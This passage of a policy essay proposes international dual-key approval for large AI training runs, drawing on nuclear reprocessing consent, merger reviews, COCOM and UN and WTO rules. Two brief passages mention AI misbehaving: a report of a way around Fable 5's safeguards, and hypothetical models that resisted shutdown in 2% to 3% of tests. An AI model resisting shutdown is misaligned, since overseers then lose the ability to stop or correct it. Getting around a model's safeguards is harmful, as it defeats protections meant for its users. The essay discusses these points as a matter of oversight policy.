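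Japan's new agreement, signed in November 1987, went much further. The United States gave Japan 30 years' consent to reprocess fuel and store plutonium at designated sites in Japan, including plants that did not yet exist. Japan could also send fuel to the British and French plants and bring back the plutonium. Japan wanted long-term rules it could plan around, in place of the individual requests it had been making for a decade.

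GAO concluded that the agreement broke the Atomic Energy Act. It accepted that the Act did not explicitly require a separate decision on every request, but said that Congress had expected officials to apply the timely-warning test meaningfully. Nobody could be confident that warning times would remain sufficient for 30 years, because inspection methods, Japan's technical abilities and its relations with the United States could all change. Under the agreement, the United States would have to rely on monitoring and, in an extreme case, its power to suspend or end the arrangement.

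GAO suggested a compromise in which the agreement would set the terms for reprocessing in advance, giving Japan the predictability it wanted. American officials would still approve each arrangement, but through a faster procedure.

Majorities of the House and Senate foreign affairs committees also objected. They asked the president to renegotiate the agreement or resubmit it with an exemption, in which case Congress would have had to vote for it. He did neither. Without an exemption, the agreement could take effect unless Congress blocked it. Congress did not, and the agreement took effect in July 1988 despite the objections of both committees that reviewed it.

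The agreement passed its 30-year mark in 2018 and continues until either country ends it. The United States still had some influence over Japan's plutonium after giving consent. The National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* cites a Reuters report that American and Chinese pressure contributed to the policy change that Japan's Atomic Energy Commission announced on its plutonium stock. But by then the United States was trying to persuade Japan to limit an activity that Washington had already approved.

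### India's two new plants

India has nuclear weapons and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it obtained a 40-year nuclear agreement with the United States in 2008, after Congress exempted it from some of the usual requirements. India insisted on broad U.S. consent to reprocess spent fuel as a sign of its standing as an advanced nuclear state, according to accounts of the talks in the Arms Control Association's *India, U.S. Agree on Terms for Reprocessing*.

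The consent was conditional on India building a new reprocessing plant under IAEA inspection and on the two governments agreeing on procedures for using it. Talks on the procedures ran from July 2009 to March 2010. The Hindu reports that the main disagreements were over how many plants the arrangement would cover and when the United States could suspend it.

The United States and India signed an arrangement on reprocessing spent fuel in July 2010, a year after talks began. It covered two new Indian reprocessing plants, and any others would need a further arrangement. It also let American officials visit the plants to check their physical protection. Congress had 30 days of session to enact a resolution against the arrangement but did not.

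India therefore did not have to seek U.S. consent for every batch of fuel, but some Indians thought it had conceded too much. Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, complained that the United States could withdraw its consent and that the visits amounted to inspections beyond the IAEA's. India had not yet built either plant when the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* discussed the arrangement, so the case shows how the two countries agreed to divide control but not how well the arrangement would work.

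### South Korea's long wait

South Korea has sought similar freedom for much longer. Its 2015 agreement with the United States followed several years of tense negotiations, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Seoul wanted a stable fuel supply, better ways to manage its growing stock of spent fuel, and support for its nuclear exports.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Republic of Korea Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* says Seoul gained advance permission to send spent fuel abroad for reprocessing, but the United States kept its right of consent over enrichment and reprocessing in Korea. The governments set up a high-level commission and continued a joint study of the fuel cycle, which might lead to advance consent later. An American assessment quoted by the Arms Control Association said only that the agreement "contains pathways" to such a decision.

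Ten years later, the United States went somewhat further. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, it said it "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea (quoted in International Panel on Fissile Materials, *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors*, 2025). This support was subject to the existing agreement and American law, so the statement did not itself give consent.

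South Korea formed a negotiating team in January 2026 to seek standing approval for both activities. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026) reports that the country needs written American consent even to enrich uranium to below 20%. Formal talks opened in Seoul on 2 June but had made no progress by 4 December.

The talks stalled partly because of a dispute over money. The fact sheet also covered tariffs, nuclear-powered submarines and $350 billion of South Korean investment. Ji (2026), in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, reports that the commitments are not legally conditional on one another. But South Korea's National Security Office acknowledged that delays in the investment projects had held up the security talks.

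In October an American official said there was still room for cooperation on enrichment and reprocessing, and that the United States needed experienced Korean companies for its own nuclear expansion. Congress may be harder to persuade. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Washington's response to Cabinet reshuffle restrained but positive, Seoul’s U.S. envoy says* quotes an unnamed Korean diplomat who considered the Democrats, soon to control both chambers, much firmer on non-proliferation. South Korea's ambassador to the United States hoped a meeting between the two presidents at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December would restart the talks.

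| Case | What the other government wanted | What the United States kept or obtained | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1977 | To start a finished plant | A 99-tonne limit and initial storage of the plutonium | About seven months |
| Japan, 1988 | Predictable consent for its whole programme | The power to suspend or end the arrangement in extreme cases | Ten years of single requests, then eight months from signature to taking effect |
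| India, 2010 | Consent for 40 years and recognition as an advanced nuclear state | IAEA inspection, a limit of two plants and a power to withdraw consent | A year from the first talks to signature |
| South Korea, 2015 | More freedom over its fuel, and a solution for its waste | Consent over enrichment and reprocessing in Korea | Several years |
| South Korea, 2025–2026 | Standing approval for both activities at home | No settlement yet | More than a year since the fact sheet |

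### Why the American key had force

The United States could influence a plant in Japan because Japan's reactors needed American-enriched uranium. The consent right also applied to fuel after delivery, so Japan could not escape it by later switching suppliers.

But the United States also depended on its partners, since Carter needed good relations with Japan and the US government wanted American firms to share in India's nuclear expansion. The two approvals for Japan and the one for India all came with limits or conditions. American consent rights seem better suited to obtaining conditions than to stopping a determined ally indefinitely, although South Korea has still not received consent to reprocess at home.

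The United States gave programmatic consent most readily to partners it trusted or wanted closer ties with. Before India, only Japan and the European nuclear community, Euratom, had received a similar advance consent to reprocess, according to Rediff. Programmatic consent made decisions faster and more predictable, but the United States gave up the chance to assess each new activity as circumstances changed. Governments still waiting for consent also resented the arrangement.

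South Koreans can point to Japan's 30-year consent and to India's consent despite its nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the grievance grew when the United States signed a nuclear deal that could allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) called this inconsistent. (A day after the signing, President Trump said that the Saudi deal would depend on the kingdom recognising Israel.)

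As far as the law settles the question, American consent depends on the risk in each case. Section 131 directs officials to consider the plant, the safeguards and the warning time, so they can in good faith give two allies different answers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* reports an active debate in Seoul about whether South Korea should have its own nuclear weapons, which makes the risk harder to dismiss.

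This answers only part of the complaint. GAO pointed out in 1988 that the Act applied the same timely-warning standard to every country without nuclear weapons, however advanced its nuclear industry. When investment delays hold up talks about plutonium, the United States cannot easily claim that it decides on proliferation risk alone. An AI agency would be more credible if it published one test for programmatic consent and explained why each applicant passed or failed.

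### From exported fuel to exported chips

In all these cases the second key belonged to a supplier state. The IAEA inspected plants, but it had no vote on whether reprocessing could begin. The 2015 Korean agreement made the consent rights reciprocal, so South Korea can in principle object to reprocessing in the United States of material covered by the agreement. No international body had consent rights over the American nuclear programme as a whole.

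Exported chips would be the nearest AI equivalent of the fuel. If country C made the 320,000 chips for the example run and sold them to the company in A, C could make the sale conditional on a right to approve any run above 10²⁷ operations. It could also claim a say over what happened to the resulting model, much as the United States does over plutonium from its fuel. But if A made its own chips, C would have no such right, and A might be the country whose runs most needed an outside check.

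A treaty could turn C's right into an international key by requiring C to consent only when the agency did. C would then have to accept that the agency could spoil a sale or reject a run by one of C's allies. C would also have to apply the same rule to its own companies, or buyers would have a grievance much like South Korea's.

Chips also give a supplier less continuing influence than fuel does. A reactor needs new fuel regularly, whereas a company can train on the same chips for several years. C could threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, but that would not stop a run already under way on the old ones. Chips that checked for a current licence would give C more control, if anyone could build them securely.

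A 30-year consent would make little sense for AI, given how fast training runs have grown. GAO's compromise fits better. The agency could agree in advance on the conditions for a familiar kind of run and then decide quickly on each application. Frontier runs are few enough that deciding on each one separately should not be much of a burden, and the agency could consider what developers had learned from the previous run.

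## Rival states as key-holders

The United States held its key over spent fuel in countries it mostly wanted as partners. But B would hold a key over its main competitor's most valuable AI project, and could gain from refusing approval even if the example run were perfectly safe.

B might also have honest reasons to want a stricter standard than A does, since it would share the risk of an accident but few of the profits. A refusal is purely for advantage only if B would have approved an identical run by one of its own companies. Nobody can directly observe what B would have done, but considering it helps in judging real cases.

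### What a refusal is worth to B

Let *s* be the value to B of refusing on safety grounds alone, which is the expected harm it avoids minus any benefit it would have had from the model. Let *a* be what B gains by delaying A's company, and *r* the expected cost of A's retaliation. B comes out ahead by refusing if:

*s* + *a* > *r*

Suppose the run is safe and would bring B $100 million in benefits, so *s* is −$100 million. If the delay is worth $500 million to B and retaliation would cost it $300 million, refusing leaves B $100 million better off. If retaliation would cost $600 million, B is better off consenting.

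Fear of retaliation also discourages honest refusals. Suppose instead that the run is dangerous and that refusing it is worth $200 million to B, all of it from safety. If B expects retaliation to cost it $300 million, it would still do better not to refuse.

A rival state is most tempted to refuse when the race is close. In the earlier example, where B's company is 59 days behind, a 90-day delay lets it go first. If the company were two years behind, B would gain much less from the same delay and might prefer to let the run happen and use the finished model. B also gains less if its own run needs the agency's consent, because A could delay that run in return.

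That threat is weaker against a country with few runs of its own. If A's companies apply four times a year and B's apply once, B can delay four projects while A can delay only one. A would probably look for something else to withhold, such as chips or access to its market.

B could easily describe a selfish refusal as a safety decision, because it can always say that the company's forecast is too uncertain. Its officials may sincerely believe this, since people tend to find doubtful evidence more alarming when it concerns a competitor.

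Competition regulators have decades of experience with this problem from merger control. When two large companies want to merge, the regulator in every major market where they sell may review the deal, and one refusal often ends it everywhere.

### General Electric and Honeywell

In 2000 General Electric (GE) agreed to buy Honeywell, another American maker of aircraft equipment, for about $42 billion. The US Justice Department was largely content with the merger once GE agreed to limited concessions, including selling a military helicopter engine business. But the European Commission prohibited the merger on 3 July 2001.

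The Commission had jurisdiction because of the companies' sales, as Chambers' *Offshore shell onshore roots* explains. Their combined worldwide turnover exceeded €5 billion, and each sold more than €250 million a year in the European Community. The merger agreement made European approval a condition of completing the deal, so the companies gave up the whole transaction that October.

American officials suspected that the Commission was protecting European companies. Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick (2018) recall in *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?* that Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill called the decision "off the wall", and that members of Congress accused the Commission of promoting European industry at the expense of American competitors. But these accusations came from the losing side and do not establish what the Commission wanted.

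The companies went to court, and the Court of First Instance issued its judgments on 14 December 2005, more than four years after the deal failed. It found errors in the Commission's reasoning, including its prediction that the merged company would squeeze out competitors by selling engines and aircraft electronics as a bundle. But it upheld the prohibition because the Commission had shown harm to competition in three narrower markets.

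The judgments are some evidence against a protectionist motive, because they show that the Commission had lawful grounds to prohibit the merger. They don't rule one out, since an official can have both a good legal reason and a selfish one. The same difficulty could arise in the example run if B found a real flaw in the company's plans but would have overlooked it in an application from its own company.

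An authority can also use its power by attaching conditions to its approval. In 1997 the Commission required Boeing to give up exclusive supply contracts with its main American customers before it could buy McDonnell Douglas. According to Aktas, de Bodt and colleagues (2011) in *Market reactions to European merger regulation*, the contracts had nothing to do with the merger, and American critics said that the Commission was protecting Boeing's European competitor, Airbus. Similarly, B might approve the example run only on conditions that slowed A's company more than they improved safety.

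### Qualcomm and NXP

The American chip designer Qualcomm agreed in October 2016 to buy NXP, a Dutch chipmaker. The deal, eventually worth about $44 billion, needed approval in nine jurisdictions, and by early 2018 China was the only one that had not given it. In July the United States and China began imposing tariffs on each other's goods. The companies' deadline passed on 25 July without a Chinese decision, so Qualcomm dropped the purchase and paid NXP a $2 billion termination fee.

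China never formally refused approval. Its market regulator said afterwards that Qualcomm's proposed concessions had not resolved its competition concerns, and its commerce ministry denied any connection with the trade dispute. The competition concerns were plausible, because Qualcomm was a major supplier to Chinese phone makers and the European Commission had also attached conditions to its approval.

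The best evidence of a political motive came in December. After Trump and Xi agreed to a tariff truce in Buenos Aires, the White House said that Xi was open to approving the deal if the companies presented it again. If competition had been the only obstacle, the truce shouldn't have removed it. However, this was the American account of Xi's position, and Qualcomm did not test it by reviving the purchase.

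Delay appeals to B because B never has to defend a decision. A request for one more test looks like ordinary caution, and a company paying for 320,000 idle chips may give up or offer a concession before anyone can prove that the request had another motive.

### Meta and Manus

In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, an AI agent that can do tasks such as market analysis with little human help. The price was about $2 billion. Manus's developer, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore earlier in 2025.

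On 27 April 2026 a Chinese government office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase of Manus and ordered the companies to undo it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported the decision in a single sentence. The office gave no reasons, and Chinese law does not allow an appeal.

Meta had already completed the deal and built some of Manus's technology into its own products. Manus nevertheless resumed operating independently of Meta on 1 September, after some users had to back up and restore their data, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. In October its parent company raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. The Standard's *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit* reports that existing investor Tencent,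 a Chinese technology company, also took part.

The Chinese government said only that it had followed its laws, and Global Times cited analysts who said the approach did not single out any country. According to Deng, in *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'*, a spokesman for the planning commission that houses the review office said the commission had never told Chinese technology companies to refuse foreign investment.

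Most outside observers thought competition with the United States had influenced the decision. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, suggests several concerns, including the loss of data and skilled people and Manus's apparent attempt to escape Chinese rules by moving. He thinks the most important may have been that the sale would weaken China's position in AI. Zhou is a lawyer in Beijing, but he inferred these reasons from the circumstances because no official reasoning had been published. The Chambers article, also written from a Chinese lawyer's perspective, describes the decision as partly a way to protect the domestic AI industry.

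A Financial Times source who had heard about the thinking behind the decision said the government wanted to deter similar sales and gain leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, attributed the decision's unusual timing and force to international competition in AI entering a "white-hot stage". A single anonymous source and a semi-official commentary do not prove the motive, but they are probably closer to the government's thinking than the lawyers' inferences.

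Unlike in the other two cases, China treated Manus as a Chinese project that a foreign company wanted to take, so its position resembled that of A's regulator guarding a national champion. It also acted under a national security law, not merger control. A government that regards AI leadership as part of its security can refuse a rival to gain an advantage and sincerely call that a security decision. B could do the same if the treaty let members refuse a training run on national security grounds.

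### Retaliation

The United States had already forced the Chinese company ByteDance to reduce its share of TikTok's American business to below 20%, and since January 2025 it has restricted American investment in some Chinese chip, quantum computing and AI companies. In October 2026, six months after China's own review office stopped the Manus sale, the US Treasury proposed wider restrictions. China's commerce ministry accused it of "overstretching the concept of national security" and reserved the right to respond, according to Xinhua's *China voices firm opposition to U.S. proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (2026).

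Both governments had their own reasons for these measures, and the American restrictions on investment began before the Manus sale, so the measures were not simply responses to one another. But Aktas, de Bodt and Roll (2004) had warned in *Market Response to European Regulation of Business Combinations* that "regulatory reciprocity" was likely once authorities blocked mergers between foreign companies. A country can retaliate because it suspects that a refusal was political, even if it has no proof.

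If A answered B's refusal by blocking B's next run, both countries would lose ground to any state outside the treaty. That gives both a reason not to retaliate, though a weaker one if they are far ahead of everyone else. Someone who wants all large training runs to stop might welcome this deadlock, but the companies that agreed to the review would not have agreed to it.

### Two studies of European mergers

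Three famous cases cannot show how often a regulator favours its own side. Aktas, de Bodt and Roll (2007) used share prices to look for a pattern of favouritism in European mergers in *Is European M&A Regulation Protectionist?*

They compared European competitors' share prices around each merger's announcement with the prices predicted from the wider market's movement. If investors expect a merger to raise prices for customers, competitors' shares should rise, because those companies can charge more too. If investors expect the merged company to charge less or offer better products, competitors' shares should fall. A regulator that cared only about customers should therefore worry less about a merger when competitors' shares fall.

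The researchers then estimated how the chance of intervention varied with the buyer's nationality and competitors' share prices, controlling for deal size and other factors. Intervention meant an in-depth investigation or an approval with conditions. They found that the Commission was more likely to intervene against foreign buyers when European competitors' shares fell further, as one would expect if it was protecting those competitors.

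Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick assembled a much larger set of decisions and asked whether the Commission treated foreign buyers more harshly in general. Aktas and colleagues also repeated their own test with later mergers.

| Study | Mergers | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aktas and colleagues, 2007 | 290, from 1990 to 2000 | Was intervention against foreign buyers more likely when European competitors lost value? | Yes |
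| Aktas and colleagues, 2011 | 474, from 1990 to 2007, including the original 290 | The same, with a separate estimate for the 184 mergers from 2001 to 2007 | No longer in the later period |
| Bradford and colleagues, 2018 | More than 5,000, from 1990 to 2014 | Did the Commission intervene more often or more extensively against foreign buyers? | No, and if anything less often |

The results conflict less than their titles suggest. Aktas and colleagues found that even in the 1990s, the buyer's nationality made no significant difference by itself. The bias appeared only when the buyer was foreign and European competitors had losses, and an average over all foreign buyers can hide it.

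Suppose 100 of 1,000 purchases by foreign companies would hurt European competitors. If the Commission challenges 15% of those and 5% of the other 900, it challenges 60 in all, or 6%. If it also challenges 60 of 1,000 purchases by European companies, the overall rate is the same for foreign and European buyers, even though the Commission challenges foreign purchases more often when they would hurt European competitors.

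The periods studied also matter. Aktas and colleagues found that the bias faded from about 2002, when the Court of First Instance overturned three of the Commission's prohibitions and criticised its economic analysis. A dataset that runs to 2014 includes many years after then. The court may have caused the improvement, but the evidence is mixed, since the shares of likely foreign buyers fell after the first judgment, when the researchers had expected them to rise.

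The share-price method works only for publicly traded companies, which leaves out most mergers. Falling shares can also have an innocent explanation. In the GE case, the Commission feared that the merged company would drive out its competitors and then raise prices, and investors who expected the same would have sold those competitors' shares too. The larger study avoids small samples, but a rare political decision in a very important case would barely affect its averages.

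The earlier researchers also became more cautious. Their working paper, *European M&A Regulation is Protectionist*, called its findings "unambiguous", but the published version said they "raise a suspicion" of protectionism. The more cautious claim seems about right for the 1990s, and Bradford and colleagues make a good case that there was no general bias against foreigners. ICLE, an American think tank, points out in an issue brief that the Commission has also blocked a merger of European champions, the train makers Siemens and Alstom.

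Researchers would have far fewer decisions to study in AI. Suppose that A submits ten safe runs and that a fair reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of such runs. That reviewer would refuse two or more of the ten about 9% of the time by chance. If B refused 20% of safe runs to slow A down, it would refuse fewer than two of the ten about 38% of the time and probably attract no suspicion. With only a handful of frontier runs a year, B could use its position selfishly for several years before anyone could tell from the record.

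### COCOM

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted exports of strategic goods to communist countries through a committee in Paris, known as COCOM. If a company in one member country wanted to sell an embargoed machine to the Soviet Union, its own government had to be willing to license the sale, and then every other member had to agree to an exception. This was dual-key approval, with the committee as the second key-holder. COCOM was not based on a treaty, so each government enforced the committee's decisions through its own law.

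COCOM's members were allies with a common adversary, but they suspected one another of commercial motives. European and Japanese exporters thought the United States sometimes objected to their sales in order to help American competitors. Americans thought their allies cared more about orders than about security. The Americans had some reason for this suspicion. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced tools for shaping submarine propellers after falsely describing them as a simpler model that did not need COCOM's consent.

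After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States stopped agreeing to exceptions for the Soviet Union and kept to this policy for most of the next decade. The policy covered American companies too, so it was hard to attack as discrimination. But western Europe sold the Soviet Union more industrial equipment than the United States did, so it had more to lose. American farmers sold the Soviet Union large amounts of grain, which COCOM did not restrict, and in 1981 President Reagan lifted the partial embargo his predecessor had placed on those sales.

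A uniform rule on training runs could favour one side in the same way. If B's companies specialised in small, efficient models, B could vote to refuse every run above 10²⁷ operations, including its own, and lose very little. We would then learn nothing by asking whether B would approve an identical run by its own company, because its companies would not want one.

### When a board holds the key

The merger authorities each decided alone, but on the agency's board B would need other members to vote with it, unless the treaty gave every member a veto, as COCOM did. Most of the others would gain nothing from delaying A, so B would have to convince them that the danger was real, and their experts could check B's argument. But some members might vote with B anyway because they depend on it for trade or protection, or because their own AI companies want time to catch up.

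A board also makes it harder for A to retaliate. When the Commission blocked GE's purchase, everyone knew whom to blame. If the board votes in secret, A may not know which members opposed its run. Secrecy would protect a small country that wanted to refuse a powerful one for good reasons, but it would also protect B if it refused for bad reasons. Publishing the votes and the reasons would let outsiders compare how B treats A's applications with how it treats its own, but would expose the small country to pressure.

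A and B would meet on the board repeatedly, which creates the opposite danger that they could agree to support each other's runs to avoid delays. Such a bargain would prevent selfish refusals, but B might also ignore a serious flaw in the example run so that A would overlook one in B's next application. If the two had enough allies on the board, the agency would approve almost everything they submitted.

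The treaty could let B question the company and read the board's reasons but not vote on A's runs, and set the same terms for A when B applied. B would still see that A's companies faced a real test, which is one of its main reasons for joining. But the other members would then decide, and few of them would have experience training a model on that scale.

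## Rules against political refusals

Keeping B out of the vote would prevent some selfish refusals. But other members might still vote to slow A down, and the treaty might let B vote anyway. A company refused for the wrong reasons would need rules to rely on. It would want to know which grounds the agency may use, why it refused, who could vote, whether others had faced the same test, and who could correct the decision.

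### A closed list of grounds

The UN Charter opens membership to peace-loving states that accept its obligations and are able and willing to carry them out. In the 1940s the Soviet Union would vote for some applicants only if others were also admitted, and the General Assembly asked for a legal opinion on whether a member could do this. The International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that it could not (*Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations*, 1948).

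The majority treated the Charter's list of conditions as complete, because the conditions would mean little if members could add others. The Security Council's political character did not exempt it from the treaty that defined its powers. Members also had to consider each application on its own merits, since otherwise nobody could tell whether an applicant met the conditions. Four of the dissenting judges argued that members could also weigh political considerations if they acted in good faith.

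The majority's rule left members much room to vote on political grounds. They could consider any factor that they could "reasonably and in good faith" connect with the conditions. The Court said that a voter's private reasons were "subject to no control", so it could rule only on what members said about their votes. A delegate quoted in a United Nations meeting record thought the opinion ruled out objections to an applicant's ideology or form of government. But a hostile member could easily present an applicant's ideology or government as evidence that it was not peace-loving.

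The opinion was advisory, and the deadlock continued. TIME's *United Nations Five More Nyets* describes the Soviet Union's 51st to 55th vetoes, cast against five applicants in 1952. The Soviet Union offered to stop vetoing eight Western-backed countries if the Council admitted five communist ones, but the Council refused.

By December 1955 most governments had given up resisting such a bargain. According to the United Nations yearbook, the General Assembly asked the Security Council to consider 18 applicants together, after a committee had rejected Cuban amendments that would have mentioned the Court's opinion. Australia's delegate admitted he supported the resolution out of political necessity. The Soviet Union vetoed 13 of the 18, then withdrew most of its objections the next day, and 16 countries joined on 14 December.

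The Council and the Assembly voted on each of the 16 separately, which France had argued was enough to satisfy the Charter. The members thus followed the 1948 opinion in form but still made the kind of deal it had ruled out. A and B could likewise trade consents even if each training run were voted on separately.

A closed list would still stop B from openly demanding lower tariffs in return for its vote, and would give an appeal panel a text to apply. The treaty should require B to connect its objection to a listed hazard. Otherwise B could argue that almost anything it disliked about A's company, even a copyright dispute, showed that the company could not control its model.

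### Reasons in writing

If a panel can review only stated reasons, B must give reasons. Since April 2022, the UN General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a Security Council veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Vetoing states do not have to explain themselves at these meetings but have always chosen to speak, according to a study of the veto by the research organisation Security Council Report (2026). By the end of 2025, the Assembly had held 13 such debates.

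The vetoes have continued. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the Assembly met on 1 October to discuss a Chinese and Russian veto of a US-backed panel of experts on sanctions against Iran. A government that explains its veto after the vote can also choose whichever justification sounds best by then.

Statements from the time of a decision are more useful, as Greece found when what is now North Macedonia took it to court. In 1995 Greece had promised not to object to the country joining international organisations, unless it would be called something other than "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia" in them. At their Bucharest summit in April 2008, NATO's members declined to invite the country to join until it had settled its name dispute with Greece.

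NATO makes such decisions without a formal vote, so there was no recorded Greek veto. In the International Court of Justice's *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011), the judges relied on diplomatic letters and public statements in which Greece had made the name dispute the "decisive criterion" for its acceptance. The judges did not have to decide whether Greece had caused NATO's decision, because Greece had promised not to object at all. They ruled against Greece by 15 votes to one.

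Greece also argued that its neighbour had broken the agreement first. The judges found only one proven breach, in 2004, when the neighbour's army used a banned symbol. That use ended the same year, and the judges saw no evidence that it was why Greece objected in 2008.

An AI treaty could build on this by requiring each member that votes no to file its reasons with its vote. On appeal, the member could add a new reason only if it had new evidence. If members don't have to give reasons, a company may not learn what it has to fix. The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards, and Sexton says the government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed.

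### Who may vote

Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization decides disputes between member states about the treaty. A Council member may not vote on a dispute to which it is a party.

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter has a similar rule for the Security Council, but it covers only decisions about settling disputes peacefully, not sanctions or military force. Security Council Report cites eight cases between 1946 and 1951 in which members complied and 16 between 1952 and 1990 in which they did not. Members have very rarely followed the rule since 1960, when Argentina declined to vote on Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from its territory.

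In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution declaring that the coming referendum in Crimea would have no validity. The draft urged the parties to resolve "this dispute" peacefully, which brought it within the part of the UN Charter where a party to a dispute must abstain from voting. Yet *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017) reports that no Council member said at the meeting that Russia had to abstain. The other permanent members may have kept quiet because they did not want the rule applied to themselves.

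The Charter also leaves "party to a dispute" undefined. In March 2026 Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution that would define the term (Security Council Report, *In Hindsight*, 2026). Proxy wars make a definition harder to write. *The Judge Who Armed the War* (Bhattacharjee, 2026) discusses the duty to abstain in connection with Russia's veto of a draft resolution on Sudan that the other 14 Security Council members had supported.

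The aviation rule is easier to apply because a state has to file a formal complaint that names the other party. Council members also have no veto to protect. But the Council has had few cases. It reached its first decision on the merits only in May 2025, when it found that Russia had broken the treaty in the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17.

When the example run comes before the board, B is not yet in a dispute, so the aviation wording would let it vote. An AI treaty could instead bar from voting the applicant's home state and any state whose companies had applied in the past year for a run of more than 10²⁷ operations. The agency's staff could draw up that list from their own files and leave those states' votes out of the count, so no state would have to disqualify itself. The barred states could still submit evidence, so the board would keep some of their expertise.

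### The same test for everyone

Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a government that blocks imports to protect human, animal or plant health must base the measure on scientific principles and may not maintain it without sufficient scientific evidence. The government also may not discriminate arbitrarily between countries with similar conditions, including by favouring its own producers.

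Australia lost a case under these rules in 1998. It had banned uncooked Canadian salmon to keep out fish diseases, but it allowed imports of live ornamental fish and herring for bait, which posed at least as great a risk. The WTO's Appellate Body concluded that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade and that Australia had not properly assessed the risk from the salmon.

The comparison did not require another country's salmon. Similarly, if B's companies never propose a run like A's, a panel could judge B by how it treats the same hazard elsewhere, for example when its companies release a model that has resisted shutdown in tests.

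Sexton similarly compares Fable 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. He considers the two about equally capable and asks whether a report of the same kind of flaw in GPT-5.5 would have led to the same order. Nobody can answer that from one case, but a duty of equal treatment would oblige the government to explain any difference in treatment.

The WTO's demand for evidence fits AI less well. Under its rules, trade may go ahead unless a government can justify blocking it. Under dual-key approval, a training run may not start until the company has justified it. If B had to prove that the example run would escape control, it would almost never succeed, because nobody can test the model yet.

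WTO law partly addresses cases where scientific evidence is insufficient. A government may take a provisional measure based on the information it has, but it must seek more information and review the measure within a reasonable time. The agency could likewise refuse a training run because evidence was missing, if it specified what evidence would be enough and required the same of every applicant.

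### B's objection to the example run

Suppose that B can vote and casts the deciding vote against the example run, citing the risk of loss of control. That ground is on the closed list, so the list would not expose a pretext. B's written reasons commit it to a particular claim, but a clever official can write a plausible one. A pretext is most likely to show when a panel compares B's reasons with B's own conduct.

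| What the panel would ask | What B would have to produce | What would suggest a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| How could people lose control of the model? | A sequence of events that the company's safeguards would not stop | A general complaint that forecasts are uncertain |
| What supports this? | Test results or a written analysis by qualified experts, completed before the vote | Evidence gathered only after the company appealed |
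| What would B accept? | A test and a passing result | No result that would satisfy it |
| What has B required at home? | Its regulator's file on the most similar project | A weaker requirement for its own company |

Suppose an earlier model from A's company resisted shutdown in four of 200 tests, or 2%, and B refuses the company's new run because it says it cannot accept more than 1%. B's file shows that its regulator approved a similar run after a model had resisted in six of 200 tests, or 3%. The samples are too small to show that B's model was worse, but B's stated limit cannot explain why it approved one run and refused the other.

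B might have a good answer. Perhaps its company's data centre can cut power to every chip within a second and A's cannot. The panel could check that, and A's company could install the same equipment. If B has no answer, the panel should set the refusal aside.

If the file instead showed that B had refused its own company's run over the same test result, B's refusal of the competitor's run would stand, even if B was glad to delay it. That seems acceptable, since the competitor would have a real problem to fix.

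Experts disagree about loss of control, so the panel would also need to know how far to second-guess B. WTO judges have held that a government may rely on a minority view from qualified and respected scientists. They have also said that a WTO panel should check whether coherent reasoning and respectable evidence support the government's risk assessment, rather than make its own. The panel should apply that test to B's science and be much stricter about unequal treatment, which it can assess without deciding who is right about AI.

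If B refuses to hand over its regulator's file, the panel could assume that the file would have hurt B's case, as WTO panels can when a government withholds evidence.

### What winning an appeal is worth

Greece's neighbour won in court, but the ruling did not get it into NATO. The judges declared that Greece had broken its promise, but declined to forbid a repeat because they presumed its good faith. Judge Xue objected in her dissent that the ruling would have no effect on NATO's decision. According to NATO, its members repeated the same condition at later summits and invited the country only in July 2018, after it had agreed with Greece to change its name. It joined as North Macedonia on 27 March 2020 (NATO Allied Command Transformation's *North Macedonia Joins NATO as 30th Ally* (2020)).

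A similar declaration would be little use to A's company. The panel could approve the run itself, but then lawyers would hold the international key. A remand would be better: the panel would cancel the refusal and send the application back to the agency with a deadline. The agency would have to decide again without relying on the reason the panel rejected. If the agency's staff had already approved the run and the board didn't decide by the deadline, that approval would be treated as confirmed.

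If the company has 10 days to appeal, the panel 30 days to rule and the agency 15 days to decide again, the whole process takes 55 days. Leaving the chips idle that long costs about $845 million at the earlier rental price, even if the appeal succeeds.

But a quick appeal makes a selfish refusal less attractive. In the earlier example, a selfish refusal left B $100 million ahead after $300 million of retaliation. Suppose that refusal caused a 90-day delay. If an appeal cuts the delay to 55 days, and B's gain and lost benefits shrink in proportion, the gain falls from $500 million to about $306 million and the lost benefits from $100 million to about $61 million. With retaliation unchanged, refusing leaves B about $55 million worse off.

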